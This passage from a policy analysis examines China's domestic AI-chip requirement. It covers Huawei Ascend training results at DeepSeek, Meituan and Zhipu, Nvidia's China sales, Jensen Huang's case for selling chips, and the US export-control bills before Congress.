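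The delay of DeepSeek's R2 model is the clearest case of official pressure slowing a lab's work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released its R1 model that January. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the lab could not complete a successful training run on the chips. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources also blamed slow data labeling for the delay.

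Three months earlier, Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) had reported a much better result, with stable training and a model comparable to R1. The two outcomes are compatible, since Huawei's team knew the chips and used simulations to choose a model design that suited them, while DeepSeek presumably started from designs developed on Nvidia hardware. A second Huawei paper, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), reported a further 35% relative gain in utilization from more tuning, on a smaller model. Both results come from the company selling the chips, so they are better evidence of what Ascend chips can do than of what customers will get from them.

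The post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in June 2026 gives a better idea of a customer's experience. Feng distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns language from huge amounts of data, from post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and do particular tasks (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, 2026). The Shenzhen team did only post-training, starting from a model DeepSeek had already built. The team adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, so it still had to solve most of the problems in coordinating the chips, but over a much shorter run.

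*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the team's technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives a utilization of 11.67% with publicly available training recipes. Communication between chips took up 52.2% of the device time in the profiled run. The chips handled ordinary matrix multiplication well, keeping the relevant circuits busy more than 90% of the time. They were poor at sparse attention, which saves computation by having the model look at only selected parts of a long text. During sparse attention, the chips spent most of the time moving data while their arithmetic units sat idle. The team nearly tripled utilization, to 34.22%, by rewriting kernels and rearranging the work. A lab that skipped these optimizations would need about three times as many chips to finish in the same time.

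Meituan, a food-delivery company with its own AI lab, has the strongest result from outside Huawei. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan pre-trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch on more than 30 trillion tokens. The model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against the 58.6 Meituan gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meituan did not name the chip, but its engineers mention fixing errors in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips, which suggests the chip was Huawei's Ascend. The engineers also cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%. *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* (王) reports that Meituan had been adapting its systems to domestic chips since 2023.

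Meituan's figures also allow a rough estimate of what it paid in hardware. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes around six operations per active parameter per token. At the reported pace of a trillion tokens a day, the cluster was doing

$$\frac{6 \times (48 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12}}{86{,}400} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{18}$$

useful operations a second, or about 67 trillion per chip. An H200 is rated at about 990 trillion in the 16-bit format common in training. At 35% utilization, roughly 10,000 H200s would match Meituan's 50,000 chips. The rule of six leaves out some of the work, and Meituan may have used older Ascends or only part of the cluster. Even so, a company that can get 50,000 domestic chips can train a large modern model, and one with 10,000 H200s could probably do the same job.

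The evidence on Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai and the maker of the GLM models, is mostly about inference. *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), from the state-run site China.org.cn, describes 100,000 Chinese chips running a finished language model. The company did say in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, on Huawei chips. It has also built a data center in the one-gigawatt class with only Chinese chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), but that does not establish that it trained a flagship model there. Zhipu intends to do more with Chinese chips. 杨 (2026), in *智谱宣布完成约 50 亿美元融资，用于下一代 GLM 基础模型研发*, lists domestic-chip adaptation and kernel development among the uses of the roughly $5 billion that the company raised in September. According to an unconfirmed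 post on an investor site, 东方财富网's *揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线，一支150人的"闭关"远征军*, more than 150 people work on a separate team for training on Chinese chips.

Smaller cases fit the same pattern. ByteDance says it has pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, according to an article in the state-run Global Times (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). China Telecom and Huawei changed the design of Xing4.1-Preview to suit the Ascend's strengths and raised training throughput by 15% to 30%. Outside Huawei's ecosystem, *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a small image model on 224 Hygon accelerators. The developers had to debug and patch individual operations before training was stable.

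DeepSeek has no current plan to train on the Ascend 950DTs it wants for Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), although Huawei designed that chip for training, as 凤凰网 pointed out. But DeepSeek already uses Ascend chips for inference in production, and on 1 December it published the code it uses to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on them, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Chi and Xu report that users of this system typically wait 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, and that one card brings in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. If the card cost as much as a 950DT, revenue from continuous use would cover its price in about three months, before paying for power, servers and staff.

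Analysts disagree about how long DeepSeek will keep training on Nvidia chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) say Huawei's software ecosystem is already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, which suggests a slower change. Shan and Patel tested the hardware directly, but they measured single chips, and the problems in training runs arise mostly between chips.

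### How labs get around the shortage

The leading labs have done much of their training on chips rented overseas. Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, a flagship model from the Beijing lab Moonshot, according to a report in The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

On the mainland, companies buy whatever chips they can get. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered RTX Pro 5500 cards with a combined list price above $35 billion. Unofficial sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the tripled unofficial price, an eight-chip H200 server costs more than 750,000 yuan per chip. That is about three times the price of an Ascend 950DT, for at most twice the rated performance. The H200 price includes the rest of the server, which explains some of the gap, but buyers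 also seem to be paying for Nvidia's software and for chips they can use immediately.

AsiaOne reported on 2 December that the largest companies, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, are moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese chips because of the American rule on overseas rental. They have not decided how much to move. Alibaba had planned to spend even more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad. Sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Tencent's overall spending to fall, because Chinese factories cannot fill the extra orders.

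Executives have spoken openly about the shortage. On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the American rule "sets everyone back in China." A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors the company could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity. Yan Junjie, founder of the Shanghai lab MiniMax, scored his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. None of them criticized the domestic-chip requirement, but executives of Chinese companies have good reason not to criticize Beijing's policy in public.

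### Whether domestic chips slow the labs down

The November rule on overseas rental partly tests how well Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's, since a lab with a good substitute would lose little time if it lost access to Nvidia hardware. Within days, The Business Times reported that Zhipu had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. KIberblick calculates that the longer gap would delay Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027.

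GLM-5.5's delay in November is weak evidence that the chip requirement slows Chinese labs. Existing data centers have until February to obtain a licence under the rule, so lost computing power can hardly explain the delay. One of the sources blamed it partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Only the possible further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, depends on the rule.

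Moonshot has the same problem with distillation, and it turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot's figure of a year or more is also a forecast, and it assumes a total loss of access, which may never happen. But Moonshot knows its own options, and it evidently doesn't expect to replace rented Nvidia chips with domestic ones at short notice. Chinese chips could be too scarce, too hard to train on, or both. In any case, the cause would be Washington's rule, not the domestic-chip requirement.

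Some people argue that scarcity helps Chinese labs by forcing them to use computing power more efficiently. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November with 750 billion parameters and says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Yan says that MiniMax made M4 55 times more efficient in two months, partly by having it process only about 0.2% of the data in its attention calculations. Both claims come from the developers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research as a whole shifted toward compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways of saving computation after the American controls of 2022. The timing suggests that the controls may have contributed to the shift, but interest in cheaper models was growing everywhere in those years, and the study does not establish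 that they caused it.

Even if scarcity produces better methods, a lab with more chips can use those methods too. Chinese labs publish much of their work, so American competitors can apply it on far larger clusters. Zhipu is still trying to finish the much larger GLM-5.5, which suggests that it doesn't consider an efficient 750-billion-parameter model a full substitute.

Unlike general scarcity, the domestic-chip requirement diverts engineers from improving models to rewriting kernels for Ascend chips. This extra work shrinks over time because labs can share the results. DeepSeek's published inference code spares other labs some of it, and the Shenzhen team's methods could help the next group that trains a large model on the 910C. The requirement probably slows labs that train under it now. It could speed them up later if foreign supply fails and domestic output has grown enough for the software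 to matter. For the next few years, the growth in output is the less certain condition.

### How much of the cost comes from the requirement

No one has published the share of China's frontier training that takes place in state-funded centers, but the known cases suggest it is small. Moonshot relied on chips abroad, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can pay for their own data centers. The training runs with clear state involvement were less ambitious. China Telecom, a state-owned company, trained the 285-billion-parameter Xing4.1-Preview, and the Shenzhen team worked with the computing platform of 深智城, a city-owned technology group, according to 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026).

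Many publicly backed centers were not heavily used before the guidance. MIT Technology Review, citing the Chinese press, reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was idle. That figure is old and includes private centers, but it is consistent with the state planner's later survey of unused capacity. A frontier lab loses little when an inland center it never used has to replace its Nvidia chips.

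A lab that wants Nvidia chips can turn down state money. The requirement then costs it the subsidy, which a company of Alibaba's size can afford to lose. Universities and smaller developers have less choice because they depend more on subsidized computing.

Chinese import approval and U.S. export controls matter much more to the leading labs than the domestic-chip requirement does. Both apply to data centers that the labs pay for themselves, and the U.S. controls now also cover renting chips overseas. If Beijing dropped the requirement and changed nothing else, the labs could lawfully import few additional chips.

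The requirement affects these labs indirectly, because they compete with state-funded centers for Ascend chips. DeepSeek and Tencent cannot use the chips that go to half-empty public centers. This will hurt them more as they lose access to Nvidia hardware, and it would hurt them less if state-funded centers bought chips only when they had users for them.

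## How Nvidia and American policymakers answer the requirement

Nvidia had lost nearly all of its licensed business in China before Reuters reported the domestic-chip requirement. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said the company was "100% out of China" and its market share there had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune (2025). The 95% refers to about 2022, when Washington first restricted Nvidia's best chips, and Huang blamed American policy for the loss. On a 2025 earnings call he described China as a $50 billion AI market "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

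Beijing also contributed to the loss. Its regulators had already discouraged purchases of the H20 and told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D. The figure of zero also excludes chips that reached China by other routes.

Licensed sales resumed briefly in 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation products, which include the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, announced the figure on 17 November and said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At that rate, a year's sales would have been $9.6 billion, less than a fifth of the market Huang had described.

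The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources said were in Hong Kong. The unofficial mainland price was about 250,000 yuan ($37,000) per chip before it tripled, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy only about 65,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. The revenue is consistent with the report that several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia's income from the H200 therefore seems to have depended on how many chips Beijing let in.

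### Huang's case for selling

Huang made his argument at length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who played devil's advocate. Huang claimed that China already has enough computing power to build dangerous AI models, so withholding Nvidia's chips cannot prevent this. He said that China's 7-nanometer chips are roughly as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, and that abundant electricity lets Chinese companies make up for slower chips by using more of them. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions."

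This is the weakest step in the argument. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000, and electricity cannot make up for chips Huawei has been unable to produce.

Huang next claimed that programmers rarely leave a computing platform once they have built on it. He said that half the world's AI developers are in China, and compared Nvidia's position to those of x86 and Arm, the two designs behind most computer and phone processors. Patel replied that years of Tesla and iPhone sales had not stopped Chinese companies from dominating electric cars and smartphones. Huang answered, "We are not a car," explaining that a driver can change brands in a day. Patel also pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang conceded that this was possible but said it took a lot of work.

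Chinese labs' experience supports him on the amount of work, since the Shenzhen team had to rewrite kernels to get acceptable speed from Ascend chips. But a lab does most of that work once. After it has moved to Huawei's CANN software, the effort of switching again discourages it from going back to Nvidia.

Huang also argues that if Nvidia is absent, Huawei will gain customers and scale, and Chinese labs will adapt their models to its chips. Many of those models are open, so developers in India, Africa and the Middle East can download them and, in his view, will find that they run best on Chinese hardware. He said that a DeepSeek model released first on Huawei chips would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

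Patel doubted that Huawei's 7-nanometer chips could compete abroad with Nvidia products made on processes several generations newer. Huang answered that better transistors gave Blackwell a gain of only about 75% over Hopper. He put the total gain at 50 times, most of it from chip design, networking and software. His example shows how a company could do well with old transistors, but Huawei would have to match Nvidia's engineering to get the same result.

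Huang said American buyers should get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers, while Nvidia competes in China with older ones. "If we lose it, we lose it," he said. "But why do we concede it?" Patel saw a contradiction in claiming both that Chinese buyers want Nvidia's chips because they are better and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang replied that buyers with no better choice take what is available, which explains how Huawei could gain market share with inferior chips. His reply does not answer the security objection, because selling better chips still gives Chinese labs more computing power. Huang accepted this, saying "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

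He repeated the narrower version before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying that older generations of American chips should compete abroad where the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Huang also said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China after the chips had passed to server makers and their customers. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) notes that he had earlier said he was certain this was not happening.

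Smuggling complicates his argument about developers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Those chips run CUDA, so many Chinese developers stayed on Nvidia's platform while its licensed sales were close to zero.

### Whether dependence is still on offer

President Trump, the main official backer of selling older chips, allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese customers on conditions that included adequate supply in the United States. The White House still says the most advanced chips must go to American companies. This policy of keeping the newest chips at home and selling older ones is close to Huang's position.

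Washington's policy of approving chip sales to China can preserve Chinese dependence on American chips only if China buys them. Beijing has let in a small share of the chips Washington approved, and the domestic-chip requirement bars even those from new state-funded data centers. If Washington lifted all its export controls, Nvidia still could not sell to those data centers. It could at most win back private buyers, and only as many as Beijing's import approvals allowed.

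Private demand is still large, though, and the big internet companies have ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards. If Beijing lets those cards in, they will keep far more Chinese programmers on CUDA than the H200 has. Huang's case is stronger for these cards than for the H200s that American officials spent months debating, because the weaker cards add less to China's training capacity.

### The case for denying chips

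Most members of Congress who have taken up the issue want tighter controls. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) gave their argument in detail in June. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts that China has engineers, energy and capital, but argues that computing power is its "principal chokepoint" and that exports of advanced chips would relieve this one serious shortage. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia supports the same conclusion.

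Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposes selling China powerful chips or the tools to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both Amodei and Huang have a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia would profit from selling to them.

Huang replies that denying China Nvidia's chips gives Huawei a protected market. With Chinese factories already sold out in late 2026, a ban could not bring them many more sales that year, but it could help them raise prices, because buyers without access to Nvidia have little choice but to pay. The extra income can finance new factories and designs, though not the restricted lithography machines.

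In July 2026, lawmakers in Congress moved three export control measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes their terms in early December.

| Bill | Main terms | Supply it would reduce |
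|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limits remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Foreign computing power for Chinese labs |
| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips shipped abroad | Smuggled chips |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and gives allies 150 days to align their rules | Chips made in Chinese factories |

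Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, leads the push for the AI Overwatch Act, and Senator Dave McCormick backed its language on remote access. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports all three bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, gave the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defense bill. They were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, with White House support.

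The AI Overwatch Act would leave the H200 eligible for individual licences, though Congress would gain the power to block them. Huang also wants American buyers to get the newest chips first, so the argument with him is mainly over older chips, and the Act would settle less of it than the hearing suggested.

The MATCH Act is more directly relevant to the domestic-chip requirement. The requirement guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers, and limits on chipmaking equipment determine how many of those customers they can supply. Feith says this equipment may be the most important export control issue because it lets China make its own chips later, while finished chips add computing power now. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio also called controls on this equipment crucial.

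*Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), by Jack Burnham and Duncan Lazarow, was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington within a week of the Reuters report. The brief recommended that the United States restrict design software, packaging equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the parts of the supply chain that make Chinese substitutes workable. This advice makes sense if Beijing means to enforce the requirement, because limits on Nvidia sales alone would push buyers toward Huawei, as the requirement itself does.

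The Chip Security Act's legal duty to track chips would make smuggling harder, but it would also give Chinese officials a better security argument for domestic chips. The Chinese internet regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025. Nvidia has since developed Fleet Intelligence, software that helps identify where its chips are, and Huang told senators that not every customer or country would accept it.

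### Whether Beijing would replace Nvidia anyway

Some opponents of chip sales argue that China will replace Nvidia whatever Washington does, so sales only help Chinese labs until domestic chips are good enough. Patel put this argument to Huang, citing Tesla and the iPhone as examples. Feith makes it outright: "Reducing controls would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it."

H200 sales give China time, because its labs can keep training competitive models while Huawei improves its chips, and Beijing can enforce domestic purchases elsewhere without crippling its best AI companies. "Subsidize" is not quite the right word for this, since a Chinese company that buys an H200 pays Nvidia and may have less to spend with Huawei.

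Beijing reportedly admits some H200s for training and favors domestic chips for inference. A government planning to replace Nvidia gradually might choose this policy. It also fits the view that computing power is scarce in China, since officials relaxed their limits for training, where the shortage does the most harm.

Huang can also claim some support from it. A lab that trains on H200s keeps its CUDA code and the engineers who know it. He rejected Patel's premise as a "loser attitude" and said Nvidia should keep competing even if it might eventually lose. That is reasonable for a company, which earns money from every year of sales. Washington also has to consider what Chinese labs do with the chips in those years, so a temporary market is worth less to it than to Nvidia.

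Feith offers other explanations for Beijing's reluctance to admit H200s. Some officials may want to force labs onto Huawei, while others may be waiting for Washington to offer Blackwells, or may know that companies can get better chips through smuggling and overseas rental. The guidance of November 2025 counts against the idea that Beijing is only bargaining for Blackwells, because it bars the B200, a Blackwell chip, from state-funded sites, though it doesn't show what officials would let private companies buy. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas rental will test whether access to rented chips explains the reluctance. If Beijing admits more H200s as rented computing becomes scarce, its earlier refusals probably depended on companies being able to rent.

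Both sides in Washington now cite Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia chips as evidence. Feith reads the complaints about shortages and the scale of smuggling as signs that export controls work. That was a fair inference while Washington was blocking the chips. Since the H200 approvals, however, Beijing has caused part of the shortage, and unofficial prices reflect both governments' restrictions.

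The same demand shows that Beijing's import limits hurt Chinese companies. It is much weaker evidence about the domestic-chip requirement for state-funded data centers, because the firms ordering the most Nvidia chips can pay for their own data centers. It also does not show that Beijing is making a mistake, because officials may accept slower progress at Alibaba or ByteDance to build a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off.

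### Whether export controls caused the requirement

By Huang's account, Washington is partly responsible for the requirement. He told Patel that the controls "accelerated" China's chip industry and forced its AI developers to concentrate on domestic designs. In written remarks to House lawmakers on 1 December, he warned that a ban on all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry further.

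China's drive for self-reliance long predates the American controls. Burnham and Lazarow write that the Chinese state began spending billions of dollars on a domestic computing industry in 2014, eight years before Washington restricted AI chips and five before it cut off Huawei. Feith adds that China built leading industries in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls. Beijing has also targeted foreign products that Washington lets China buy. Its 2023 procurement guidelines were aimed at ordinary processors, which Huang says American companies still sell to China in large numbers.

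But those older policies had left Nvidia with 95% of the market. Shanghai set its first reported target for domestic AI chips in March 2024, after two rounds of American controls. The delay was partly because Chinese chips were weaker in 2022, so requiring them would have cost more. The controls probably gave China more reason to require domestic chips, by making foreign supply look less reliable, and helped those chips improve, by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

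Easing the controls is unlikely to undo the requirement, because in 2025 and early 2026 Chinese restrictions came shortly after American concessions. Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025, and the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Reuters reported the requirement on 5 November, days after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and their governments agreed to a truce over export controls. Trump allowed H200 sales soon afterwards, and by mid-January Beijing was reportedly limiting purchases.

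The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Chinese officials may have taken these reversals as a warning, since a supplier whose government can change its policy in three months is a poor choice for a data center meant to last for years. A stable American policy of selling older chips might have eased that concern. Congress now proposes to review individual licences within 30 days, which would give Chinese buyers another reason to doubt that an approved chip will arrive.
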